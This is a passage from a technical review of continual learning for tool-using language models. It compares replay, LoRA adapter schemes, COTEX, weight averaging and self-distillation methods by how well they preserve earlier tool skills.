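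3. The highest-scoring answers go into the replay store, with an equal share for each earlier task.
4. The model trains on these and the new task's examples together, with the usual loss.

Training on the model's own correct answers changes the model less than training on reference answers. If the model assigns its own answer a probability of 90%, the loss on that answer is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$. A reference answer in different words might have a probability of 20% and a loss of 1.61, so training would push the model towards the new wording even though it could already answer correctly.

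Chen and colleagues tested this on TRACE's eight tasks, which include classifying opinions, summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. None involves calling tools. Each task had 5,000 training examples, and the replay budget was 1%. The table gives final average accuracy, then backward transfer.

| Model | No replay | Ordinary replay | On-Policy Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
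| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.02% / −13.93 | 62.57% / −4.27 | 65.45% / −2.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.25% / −10.85 | 65.89% / −3.37 | 68.10% / −1.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.78% / −17.07 | 58.33% / −5.36 | 61.89% / −2.89 |

On-Policy Replay cut the remaining forgetting by 42% to 46% and raised final accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The comparison may understate its advantage because, as the researchers describe it, ordinary replay used 50 examples (1%) from each earlier task, while On-Policy Replay used 50 in total across all of them.

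With a 10% budget, the benefit was much smaller. Backward transfer on Qwen2.5-7B was −0.65, compared with −1.37 for ordinary replay, but ordinary replay had slightly higher final accuracy (66.08% against 65.92%). The method therefore seems most useful when developers can keep very few old prompts.

The results depend heavily on which answers are replayed. When Chen and colleagues replayed the model's lowest-scoring answers instead, backward transfer at the 10% budget fell to −3.47, worse than with ordinary replay. Another version of the method needs no reference answers and keeps the answers to which the model gave the highest probability. It did almost as well on average, but on one set of arithmetic problems it scored 59.57%, compared with 67.67% for the version that checked the answers, because the model sometimes gave wrong answers a high probability.

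Developers could score a new tool call by comparing it with the stored one or by running it. Comparison would accept a call that matches an outdated stored one, while running the call would catch it if it now fails. But developers would need a safe test environment to run calls, since replaying a request to book a flight might book a real one. The method still requires the old prompts, so it doesn't help if those are private or deleted.

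The gain might be smaller for tool calls than for summaries or explanations. If a request has only one correct call, the model's successful answer is identical to the stored one, so the method only selects examples the model still gets right. The method could help more when the model writes out its reasoning before the call, because the stored reasoning may be in another model's style.

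## Can adapters keep toolsets apart?

Replay requires old examples, which developers don't always have. Another way to protect old toolsets is to use adapters, the small sets of added weights that LoRA and similar methods train. They work well when each toolset has its own adapter and the system loads the right one, but a single adapter trained on one toolset after another still forgets. Only a few of the studies below added tools in stages. Another trained a model on about 2,000 tools at once, and much of the remaining evidence comes from ordinary language tasks.

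### How LoRA works

LoRA, the commonest adapter, keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trainable correction:

$$W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA.$$

If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the adapter has a rank of 16, then $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096. Together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. One of the two matrices usually starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins.

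For an input $x$, the adapter adds $B(Ax)$ to the layer's output. $A$ reduces the 4,096 numbers in $x$ to 16, and $B$ turns those 16 into 4,096 corrections. The rank, here 16, limits how many independent directions the correction can take, but not its size. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) shows that the disturbance to an old task depends on the size of the update in each direction and on how strongly the old task's inputs point that way. A rank-1 adapter that responds to every request could therefore do more damage than a rank-64 adapter that responds only to requests about trains.

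Removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly, but ways of using adapters vary widely in how well they preserve the model's ability to use earlier tools. Developers can train a single adapter on each toolset in turn, give each toolset its own adapter and switch between them, or keep several adapters active together and train them not to interfere with each other.

### One adapter for every toolset

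LoRA's reputation for reducing forgetting comes mostly from tests of skills the model had before fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics, then tested its common sense and science knowledge. After training on programming questions, the model averaged 50.9% on those tests with rank-64 LoRA and 41.4% with full fine-tuning.

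LoRA also learned less. At rank 64 it solved 41.7% of new programming problems after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%. Rank 256 closed that gap. But in mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, scoring 56.7% on the older skills compared with 55.9%. Raising the rank thus helps LoRA learn more but can also make it forget more.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, but that it can forget more at high learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) still found a substantial loss of older skills with plain LoRA, and a penalty for moving away from the original model recovered about 4 points.

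Knowledge of an earlier toolset is more vulnerable to forgetting than the original model's skills. Those skills can be recovered from the frozen weights, but everything the model learned about the first toolset is in the adapter, which the next round of training changes.

Experiments on successive tasks have produced conflicting results about how much this matters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that LoRA cut average forgetting from 19.9% to 0.6% in BERT-base. It attributes the reduction to the small number of trainable weights, because forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen. BERT-base is small and doesn't generate text, so this is weak evidence about writing tool calls.

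Wu used a far larger model, with 125 billion parameters in its main part, and taught it to inflect words in seven languages, one after another. With one shared adapter, accuracy on the six earlier languages fell by an average of 11.7 points. In Navajo, the number of correct answers fell from 23 to 8 out of 64. The shared adapter also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 55.5% to 25.0%, largely because the model more often failed to give a final answer that the scoring software could read. A tool call also fails when software can't read its format. Wu tried only one order of languages and ran it once.

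Nor did LoRA prevent forgetting in the tool experiments by Qiu and colleagues and Reddy B and colleagues.

### One new token per tool

Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ToolkenGPT*, trained even fewer weights. They froze the whole model and gave each tool a new token with its own trainable vector. A call then works like this:

1. The model writes text as usual, and at each position the tool tokens compete with ordinary words.
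2. If a tool token wins, the system pauses and shows the model a few worked examples of that tool.
3. The model follows the examples to write the arguments, and the call then runs as usual.

If $h$ is the model's internal summary of the text so far, the probabilities in the first step are

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big([W_{\text{words}};\, W_{\text{tools}}]\, h\big),$$

and training changes only $W_{\text{tools}}$, which has one row per tool. If $h$ has 4,096 numbers, 234 tools need 958,464 weights, only a little more than rank-16 LoRA adds to seven matrices of the size above.

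Hao and colleagues tested up to 234 tools, each of which looked up one kind of fact in a knowledge base. On a set of 30 tools, accuracy reached 90% with 20 real training examples per tool and 95% with 40. With 40 examples written by ChatGPT, it was 52%. On 13 arithmetic tools, LoRA answered 62% of single-step questions correctly, compared with 55% for the tool tokens. However, training LoRA took 40 minutes on eight data-centre GPUs, while training the tool tokens took two minutes on one consumer GPU.

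A new row leaves the old rows unchanged, but this may not prevent forgetting when tools are added in stages. Hao and colleagues trained their tools together, so they did not test this. In *TokMem*, Wu and colleagues taught a 3B model 50 tools in five rounds of ten, using a similar token for each tool. The vectors of newer tokens grew longer, which gave them an advantage over the frozen older ones.

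A longer vector can raise a tool's score without making the tool a better match. Suppose an old tool scores 6 on a request and a new one scores 5. If these are the only two options, the old tool has a 73% probability. If the new vector becomes 1.5 times as long, its score rises to 7.5 and the old tool's probability falls to 18%, even though the old tool still scores 6. Wu and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the new vectors. When they tried unfreezing the rest of the model, it severely forgot the earlier tools.

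### One adapter per tool

A single vector can teach a model when to call a tool, but *ToolkenGPT* still needed worked examples for the arguments. Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTool*, give each tool a whole LoRA adapter of rank 16. They first train each adapter separately on calls to its own tool, both with and without the documentation in the prompt. Then they train a gating network, a small model that compares the request and any earlier calls with each candidate tool's documentation. It gives each tool $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, and the weights add up to one. The language model uses the weighted sum of the adapters:

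$$\Delta W = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \Delta W_i.$$

If a request could be about either weather or travel, the gate might assign a weight of 0.7 to the weather tool and 0.3 to a flight search. An extra term in the gate's loss discourages putting all the weight on one tool. In the last stage, Yu and colleagues freeze the gate and retrain all the adapters, blended as they will be in use.

The tests used two benchmarks with about 2,000 tools each. The table shows the pass rate on the 765 tasks in StableToolBench and accuracy on 1,053 Berkeley leaderboard requests where the model must choose between several tools.

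| Method | StableToolBench, Llama 3.1 8B | StableToolBench, Qwen2.5 7B | Berkeley, Llama 3.1 8B | Berkeley, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaTool | 69.6% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Documentation and examples in the prompt | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 77.9% |
| One adapter shared by all tools | 35.2% | 39.3% | 58.0% | 47.0% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the shared adapter's poor scores to severe catastrophic forgetting. But that adapter was trained on all the tools together, so its problem is better described as interference or a lack of capacity. ParaTool also used about 2,000 adapters, so a fairer comparison would have given the single shared adapter a much higher rank.

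ParaTool's prompts left out the tool descriptions but listed the names of the candidate tools and their arguments. The adapters therefore only had to supply information about what each tool does and what its arguments should look like, which is an easier test than recalling everything from the weights.

No one added tools to ParaTool over time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't use a new tool until someone trains an adapter for it. The first stage would be easy to repeat for one more tool, but the last stage trains all the adapters together, so it would alter the old ones and no longer keep the tools separate. Skipping the last stage would lose much of ParaTool's accuracy, since the full method did 27.4% better than a version without it.

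### Choosing the right adapter

Giving each toolset its own adapter can replace the problem of forgetting with the problem of choosing the right adapter for each request. Suppose the system chooses correctly for 95% of requests, and the chosen adapter then produces a correct call for 80% of those. If the wrong adapter always fails, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%.

In ParaTool, the choice of router made a large difference. When Yu and colleagues kept the tool adapters but replaced the gate with each of three standard search methods, the Llama model's pass rate on StableToolBench fell from 69.6% to between 56.2% and 63.8%. The comparison somewhat favours the gate, because the adapters were trained with it.

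Yu and colleagues also made the gate load only the highest-weighted adapter. Performance in the hardest Berkeley category dropped by nearly 17%, so blending adapters can limit the damage from a wrong first choice. When the correct adapters were supplied by hand, the model did 6% better than with the gate. But that category has only 24 requests, so a single request changes the score by about 4 points. They expect the gate to struggle most with tools that have similar functions, which are also the tools most likely to interfere with each other in a shared model.

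A router can forget too. If it is a trained classifier and learns only from the newest toolset's requests, it may stop sending requests to the older adapters. They would be intact but never used, much like the old skills in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. Developers could replay old requests to the router alone, using only each request and the name of the right adapter. They could also avoid training a router. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) aims to do this without needing the adapters' original data. It also points out that some routers choose again at every layer. With 50 adapters and 32 layers, that means 1,600 comparisons instead of 50.

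Sometimes it's clear in advance which adapter to use, as it usually is with SQL dialects, so the application doesn't need a learned router like MoMQ's. A company could likewise attach one adapter to its travel-booking page and another to its payroll system. But an assistant that accepts any request has to choose the adapter based on the request itself.

### Requests that need two adapters

To counter forgetting, Qiu and colleagues train a new adapter on the frozen model for each family of skills, then send each request to exactly one adapter. A request like "Book the cheapest flight to Lyon and put it in my calendar" may need tools from two families, in which case neither adapter has learned the whole task.

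The system could instead switch adapters between calls. In *Adaptive Minds* (2025), the original model treats each adapter as a tool with a name and a description, and can call several in turn. Adding an adapter requires a new description but no other change to the system. But the original model has to divide the request correctly and pass on the details. If its prompt to the calendar adapter leaves out the arrival time, that adapter can't recover it.

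ParaTool's gate can choose a new blend at every step, so it can move from one tool to the next within a task. On the 61 most complex multi-tool tasks in StableToolBench, the Llama model passed 65.6% with ParaTool and 63.9% with documentation and examples in the prompt, a difference of one task. The Qwen model passed two more tasks with ParaTool. Blending didn't hurt on these tasks, but these results support it much less strongly than the overall averages do.

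### Adapters that stay out of each other's way

Keeping all the adapters active at once removes the need for a router, but each adapter then affects every request. Orthogonal LoRA, also called O-LoRA, tries to limit this by training each new adapter to use different directions from the old ones. Let the columns of $U_i$ be the directions that adapter $i$ uses, taken from one of its two thin matrices. While adapter $t$ trains, its loss includes a penalty:

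$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_{i<t} \lVert U_i^\top U_t \rVert^2.$$

The penalty is zero when every new direction is at right angles to every old one. For two adapters with one direction each, an angle of 60° gives a penalty of 0.25 before weighting, and identical directions give 1.

However, a new adapter can avoid overlapping with all the older adapters and still disturb the tools they were trained on. This happens if it responds to requests for those tools, and the model's internal representations of old and new requests are probably similar just before it writes a tool name.

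In *ELLA*, Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues object that strict separation also stops related tasks from sharing what they have in common and requires the system to store every old adapter to compute the penalty. Their alternative adds up all past updates and penalises a new one mainly where that sum is large. They tested it on T5-Large, an older language model, with sequences of language tasks. The table shows final average accuracy.

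| Method | Standard benchmark | Longer sequence | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA in sequence | 39.3 | 4.2 | 12.1 |
| Plain LoRA with 2% replay | 73.3 | 73.6 | 34.0 |
| Orthogonal LoRA | 71.6 | 65.3 | 23.1 |
| ELLA | 79.9 | 73.6 | 40.0 |

Orthogonal LoRA prevented most of the collapse on the first two benchmarks, but plain LoRA with a little replay of old examples beat it on all three benchmarks and tied with ELLA on the longer sequence. The constraints are therefore most useful when the old examples are no longer available.

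Orthogonal LoRA did much worse in *Sparse Adapter Fusion for Continual Learning in NLP* (2026), where Zeng, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a sequence that mixed dialogue tasks, news summaries and SQL queries. Orthogonal LoRA lost an average of 32.7 points on earlier tasks and ended with a score of 10.5. A separate adapter for each task scored 50.8, close to the 54.2 for joint training.

Separate adapters take up more storage with every task. Zeng and colleagues let each layer reuse an old adapter, add a new one or use none. This scored 51.4 with about 60% as many added weights. A reused adapter has to keep its old skills while it learns new ones, so the method also replays examples that the model generates.

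### COTEX: protecting the choice between tools

*Continual Tool-Space Extension Learning for Multimodal Agents*, from November 2026, applies a more selective constraint to tools. Its method, COTEX, starts with an agent that can already crop images, run Python and search. It then adds three vision tools one at a time, for reading text, detecting objects and estimating depth.

The method assumes that a tool call involves two decisions. The agent first decides that it needs more evidence, which is much the same for every tool, and then decides which tool to use. A new tool should share the first decision and leave existing choices alone. For each weight matrix, COTEX works as follows:

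1. It subtracts the base model's weights from the agent's. The difference is what the agent's training changed, and a standard decomposition splits it into separate directions.
2. On stored examples of tool use, it measures the gradient of the loss at the positions where the agent starts a call. The directions with the strongest gradients form the shared set, $U_{\text{call}}$.
3. Within that set, it repeats the measurement at the positions where the agent names a tool. The strongest directions here, $U_{\text{old}}$, become protected.
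4. It trains the new tool's adapter only in the shared directions that remain.
5. It finds the directions that matter for choosing the new tool, protects those too, and moves on to the next tool.

The fourth step uses the projection

$$P = U_{\text{call}}U_{\text{call}}^\top - U_{\text{old}}U_{\text{old}}^\top.$$

If the first of three shared directions is protected, a change of (3, 2, 1) along them becomes (0, 2, 1). COTEX builds this restriction into the adapter, so, unlike a penalty, it holds exactly throughout training.

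This protection is exact only within a layer. The adapter can't change that layer's output along a protected direction, but it can change the output along other directions that slightly influence the choice of tool, and those changes pass to later layers.

In the two agents tested, a shared set of 64 directions, under 2% of the total, captured 88% of the gradient for starting a call in one agent and 97% in the other.

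The main test of the old tools is VStar, whose questions about small details in large images depend on cropping. The first agent, DeepEyesV2, scored 81.7% before it learned the new tools. Its score fell to 75.9% with plain fine-tuning and rose to 83.3% with COTEX. But the COTEX agent also had an extra round of reinforcement learning, which the next table separates from the supervised fine-tuning that all the methods shared. KeepLoRA is another method that keeps new adapters away from important older directions.

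| After all three tools | VStar | Reading text | Detection | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 75.9% | 44.0% | 47.1% | 64.9% |
| Orthogonal LoRA | 78.0% | 42.2% | 51.7% | 64.9% |
| KeepLoRA | 74.3% | 43.4% | 56.3% | 87.0% |
| COTEX | 80.6% | 42.2% | 35.6% | 93.5% |
| COTEX with reinforcement learning | 83.3% | 44.0% | 47.1% | 74.0% |

With the same kind of training, COTEX still did clearly better than plain fine-tuning, losing 1.1 points on VStar instead of 5.8. Plain fine-tuning also used a separate adapter for each tool, so separate adapters alone didn't protect cropping, presumably because they all stayed active together. Even plain fine-tuning did much less damage than in the experiments that ended at zero, possibly because the agent's prompt described every tool or because the learning rate was very low.

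COTEX was less successful at protecting the tools it had just added. The agent scored 50.6% on detection when first trained on it and 35.6% after learning depth, a loss of 13 correct answers out of 87. Plain fine-tuning lost 3.5 points on detection, and the other two methods gained slightly. Reinforcement learning raised the detection score to 47.1%, but it trained on the same 87 examples used to measure the improvement. It also lowered the depth score from 93.5% to 74.0%.

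During that round, the agent went from calling the detector on 32% of detection examples to calling it on 83%. Much of the low score may therefore have come from the agent not calling the tool, rather than from using it badly.

The paper's claim that accuracy with existing tools falls by at most 0.3 points holds for the tests of cropping. But on mathematics problems where the agent could use Python, also an existing tool, accuracy fell by up to 1.6 points with COTEX. On VStar, the second agent, Metis, improved from 90.6% to 92.5% with COTEX and fell to 85.3% with plain fine-tuning. On a test of finding objects across several images, Metis fell from 63.4% to 61.6% with COTEX and to 39.8% with plain fine-tuning.

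### How many tools fit?

Every new tool in COTEX permanently reserves some of the shared directions. Suppose there are 512 shared directions, and the original tools together reserve 64, as does each new tool. The original tools leave 448, which is enough for seven new tools but leaves nothing to train for an eighth. Even if every direction in a matrix were available, 64 is just under 2% of the total, so there would be room for only a little over 50 groups of 64. Three tools are far too few to test either limit, though the later ones may already be harder to learn as the free space shrinks.

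A softer constraint would let tools overlap, at a cost that Wu's analysis makes it possible to estimate. If $m$ tools each use one direction in a space of $q$ dimensions, the average squared overlap between two tools is at least

$$\frac{m-q}{q(m-1)} \quad \text{when } m > q.$$

With 20 tools in 10 dimensions, the minimum overlap is 0.053 per pair on average. Each tool overlaps with 19 others, so its total overlap averages 1, and with 100 tools the total reaches 9. No training method can therefore keep an unlimited number of tools fully apart in a fixed space. These totals don't predict a loss of accuracy, because overlap leads to forgetting only where it affects old requests.

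Separate adapters that the system switches on and off avoid this limit because they never share the space, but they need more storage and a router. They also don't require the base model's weights, which COTEX needs to extend an agent.

### Averaging the weights

A developer can also combine separately trained weights into one model, which needs no router or extra space when in use. Wu tested a version of this in the language experiment by training a fresh adapter for each language and merging it into the model before starting the next. The model lost 7.0 points on earlier languages, compared with 11.7 for the shared adapter. Once merged, however, an adapter affects every request, and later training builds on top of it.

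Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, a paper first titled *Soup to Go*, average the weights during training. Every so often, they pull the current weights $\theta$ back towards a saved copy $a$ from before the new task:

$$\theta \leftarrow \beta a + (1-\beta)\theta.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a weight that has moved from 1.0 to 1.4 moves back to 1.2, and training continues from there. With a higher $\beta$, the model keeps more of what it learned earlier but learns less from the new training. When a 1.7B model learned law after mathematics, raising the overall strength of the averaging from 0.25 to 0.75 increased its final mathematics score from 69.9% to 73.0% and lowered its law score from 91.2% to 88.1%.

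A 14B model with one shared adapter, trained on four text-classification tasks in sequence, had an average score of 79.9% with this method and 78.6% with replay. Replay-based methods could do better on smaller models. In a separate test that trained all the weights of a 1.7B model, replay alone scored 78.8%, averaging alone scored 78.4%, and the two combined scored 79.8%.

None of these tasks involved tools, where averaging may be riskier because two sets of weights that each produce a valid call don't necessarily produce one when averaged. ParaTool offers some direct evidence. When Yu and colleagues gave every candidate tool's adapter equal weight, accuracy was lower than with any other weighting they tested, including loading only the gate's first choice.

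## Does a model forget less when it trains on its own outputs?

A model usually forgets less when it trains on its own outputs, but the method matters a great deal. In one sequence of four skills, reinforcement learning preserved a model's tool use, while a form of self-teaching destroyed most of it. Both methods are on-policy, meaning the model trains on outputs it has just produced, and unlike replay, neither needs examples from earlier toolsets. In almost all the tool results below, the models learned tool use as one skill among several, with the tools described in the prompt.

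### One request, two correct calls

Suppose a user asks for a train to Lyon on Friday. Both of these calls are correct:

```
search_trains(to="Lyon", day="Friday")
search_trains(day="Friday", to="Lyon")
```

Before training, the model puts the destination first in 45% of its calls and the day first in 15%. Both orders are correct, and the other 40% of its calls are wrong. If the training examples always put the day first, supervised fine-tuning changes the model more than the task requires, because it also trains the model to stop putting the destination first. Reinforcement learning rewards both orders, so the model only has to stop making the wrong calls.

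The invented figures below show how far each kind of training would move the model. The last column is the KL divergence of the trained model $\pi$ from the original $\pi_0$, this time weighted by the trained model's probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

| | Destination first | Day first | Wrong | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
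| Before training | 45% | 15% | 40% | 0 |
| Imitating day-first examples | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.90 |
| Rewarding any correct call | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Learning from a teacher that leans towards day first | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.65 |

The rewards row shows the smallest change that removes every mistake, which real training would only approximate. If larger shifts cause more forgetting, as *RL's Razor* suggests, imitation risks the most forgetting here.

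### A model that teaches itself

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each answer, and developers often have only a set of worked examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a method for this case, called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). It uses the same model as both student and teacher:

1. The student gets the user's request $x$ and writes an answer $y$.
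2. The teacher gets the same request plus a worked example $c$, with an instruction to give an answer of its own.
3. The teacher does not write anything. It assigns probabilities to each token of the student's answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss is the KL divergence between the two, averaged over answers that the student writes:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)} \right].$$

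If the student gives a call a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it only 5%, the term for that call is $\log(0.60/0.05) = \log 12 \approx 2.5$, so training makes the call less likely. In practice, the researchers compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, and they got better results with the KL divergence reversed. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, because a frozen teacher could not improve along with the student and using the student's current weights made training unstable.

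On ToolAlpaca, where each prompt contains an API description and a request, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the tasks on its own and 100% as the teacher, with a worked example in its prompt. The example was the correct answer to that same request, so the perfect score is not very surprising. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model is more informative. It was only 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to imitate the examples. The teacher could therefore give the student a correct target that was much closer to the student's existing behaviour.

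The trained models differ in how much they forget, as expected. The table gives their scores after training on ToolAlpaca alone. Six general tests, including the two in the last columns, measure the older skills.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool use | Average of older skills | Following instructions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.9% | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.2% | 56.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
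| The same, followed by repair | 63.1% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 68.9% |
| SDFT | 70.6% | 65.4% | 71.9% | 68.3% |

With SDFT, the model learned more about tool use and lost almost none of its earlier skills on average. In the repair version, the fine-tuned model trained on its own answers to general prompts, with the original model as the teacher. This recovered most of the lost skills without reducing tool accuracy, so developers who have already fine-tuned a model may not need to start again.

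Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in sequence. The model kept each skill as it learned the next when trained with SDFT, but with supervised fine-tuning its score on each skill dropped soon after training moved to the next. They report these results only as curves, scaled so that 0 is the original model's score and 1 is the best score either method reached. The curves show a clear difference between the methods but not how many points each skill lost.

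### What self-distillation costs

SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and about four times as long, because the student model generates answers during training. Training on a few thousand short tool calls may still take little computation or time.

SDFT also needs a model that can learn from an example in its prompt. On the science questions, a 3B model did worse with SDFT than with supervised fine-tuning, while a 7B model did four points better and a 14B model seven points better. The method works poorly when the desired behaviour is very different from what the model already does, such as writing out its reasoning when it normally doesn't.

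The student can also pick up phrases from the teacher such as "Based on the text...", even though only the teacher has a text to refer to. Stray words like these could make a tool call unreadable to the application. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training stopped the student from picking up these phrases.

SDFT has another advantage for models that reason before they answer. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that included no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning shortened its responses by 29% and cut accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that records only the final tool calls could do similar damage, because it teaches the model to skip its reasoning.

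### A related method that failed

Self-distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) applies a similar idea when there are no worked examples. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the model attempts each task several times. The teacher then gets either a correct attempt or feedback such as an error message. In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is to leave out $n$. The teacher then lowers the probability of the code that sets the end of the range.

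They compare SDPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO also makes several attempts, but gives each one a single score. In its simplest form, it calculates

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average. If two of eight tool calls are correct, each correct call gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes every token in the correct calls more likely and every token in the wrong calls less likely. SDPO instead adjusts each token separately, which gives it much more information per attempt.

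In the SDPO paper's own test, SDPO improved the model more than GRPO did and caused slightly less forgetting. After training on programming problems, an 8B model's score on them rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. Its average on tests of other skills fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. But the difference in forgetting is only 0.6 points, and the model learned only one new skill, so the test is weak evidence about forgetting over a longer sequence of skills.

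Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran that longer sequence in *Denser ≠ Better*, training Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and then coding. The table shows the model's ToolAlpaca score after each stage, using the version of SDPO with a frozen teacher.

| After training on | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 48.90% | 48.90% |
| Mathematics | 52.06% | 50.48% |
| Science | 48.49% | 52.06% |
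| Tool use | 37.35% | 58.71% |
| Coding | 9.93% | 57.72% |

SDPO ended 39 points below the original model. The score fell by 11 points while the model was training on tool use itself, so that part of the loss was not forgetting. When the same model trained only on tool use, SDPO raised its score to 55.51%, so the earlier mathematics and science training must have interfered with learning. The model lost another 27 points during coding training, which fits the usual definition of forgetting. The tool descriptions were in the prompt throughout, but they evidently did not protect the model's ability to use the tools.

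With GRPO, the tool-use score fell only one point after training on coding. The result was similar for Olmo-3-7B-Think, where GRPO raised the score from 18.0% to 52.6%, and it was still 50.2% after coding. SDPO never raised that model above its starting score. In both sequences, only one training stage followed tool use, so whether GRPO preserves tool skills over many stages remains untested.

A version of SDPO with a faster-moving teacher did even worse. By the end of the tool-use stage, the model scored close to zero on every test and endlessly repeated `\boxed`, the marker for final answers in the mathematics and science training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. The student writes the marker too often, the teacher develops the same tendency because its weights are updated from the student's, and training the student to match the teacher makes the marker still more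 likely. When the third stage used coding instead of tools, the model didn't collapse completely, but its tool-use score still fell to 0.7%.

The comparison with GRPO has a serious weakness. SDPO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ten times GRPO's, and a different batch size. SDPO changed the weights and responses more, as one would expect from larger steps. Some of its forgetting may therefore come from these settings rather than from self-distillation.

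Supervised fine-tuning did no better in a test on a related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After training on mathematics, science and then tool use, the model scored zero on everything, including the tool use it had just been trained on. This looks more like a breakdown in training than ordinary forgetting, so it is weak evidence about how well supervised fine-tuning would have done if carefully tuned.

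### Why partly similar tasks may suffer most

Wang and colleagues also trained models on a single skill and looked at which other skills got worse. To measure how similar two tasks were, they converted the questions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and calculated the distance between the two sets. These are some of their results for SDPO with a frozen teacher:

| Trained on | Tested on | Distance | Change in score |
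|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (ToolAlpaca) | Berkeley tool-calling test | 0.05 | −0.2 points |
| Mathematics | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.07 | −4.2 points |
| Tool use (ToolAlpaca) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.19 | −2.2 points |
| Mathematics | Logic puzzles | 0.22 | −7.1 points |
| Science | Berkeley tool-calling test | 0.25 | −1.5 points |
| Science | Logic puzzles | 0.33 | +8.2 points |
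| Tool use (ToolAlpaca) | Logic puzzles | 0.43 | +4.9 points |

Performance mostly held steady or improved on tasks that were either very similar to the training task or very different from it. Most of the losses were on partly similar tasks. The researchers suggest that these tasks are close enough for the training to affect them, but too different to benefit.

The pattern is plausible but not firmly established. Four of the paper's six examples of harm at a middle distance involve GPQA, which may be easy to disrupt. The logic puzzles provide better support, because scores on the same test fell after training on mathematics and rose after training on science, which was further from the puzzles. But mathematics and science differ in many ways besides their distance from logic puzzles.

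The distance between requests could also be misleading for successive toolsets. It would put the two weather tools from earlier, `get_weather` and `fetch_forecast`, very close together. If the prompt describes the available service, training on one should help with the other, because both require the model to read a description and copy the right name. ToolAlpaca and the Berkeley test are similar in this way, and training on one caused almost no drop in performance on the other.

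Without the descriptions, the two tools are the hardest case described earlier, in which similar requests need different calls. Developers who want to predict interference should therefore compare the correct calls as well as the requests.

### Which ingredient protects old skills?

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, which Chen and colleagues tested separately in *Retaining by Doing*. None of their tasks involved tools. They first removed GRPO's optional penalty for moving away from the original model, which made little difference to forgetting except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

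The researchers next replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare each attempt with the group's average. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on general-knowledge questions, it lost 38.5 points on other tasks with supervised fine-tuning and none with REINFORCE or GRPO. It learned more with GRPO, gaining 14.6 points on the new task, compared with 8.6 with REINFORCE. The researchers conclude that training on the model's own current outputs is the main protection against forgetting.

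The outputs can be somewhat out of date. In a version that takes less compute, the model writes new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trains on the correct ones with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This method matched the accuracy of imitating a larger model and caused little or no forgetting. Training only on answers from the original model didn't work nearly as well. For tools, the model would write calls for all the training requests, train on the correct ones, and repeat.

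SDPO fails even though it also trains on the model's current outputs, but its training signal is different. The reinforcement learning methods reward any correct answer, whereas SDPO pulls each token towards a teacher that has seen one particular solution. Wang and colleagues prove that following such a teacher moves the model at least as far from its starting point as the smallest change that achieves the same success rate.

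In the train example, the teacher gives more probability to putting the day first, although both orders are correct. Matching the teacher gives a KL divergence of 0.65, compared with a minimum of 0.51. The extra 0.14 does not improve accuracy. It is small for one short call, but a long answer contains hundreds of tokens where matching the teacher can add unnecessary divergence.

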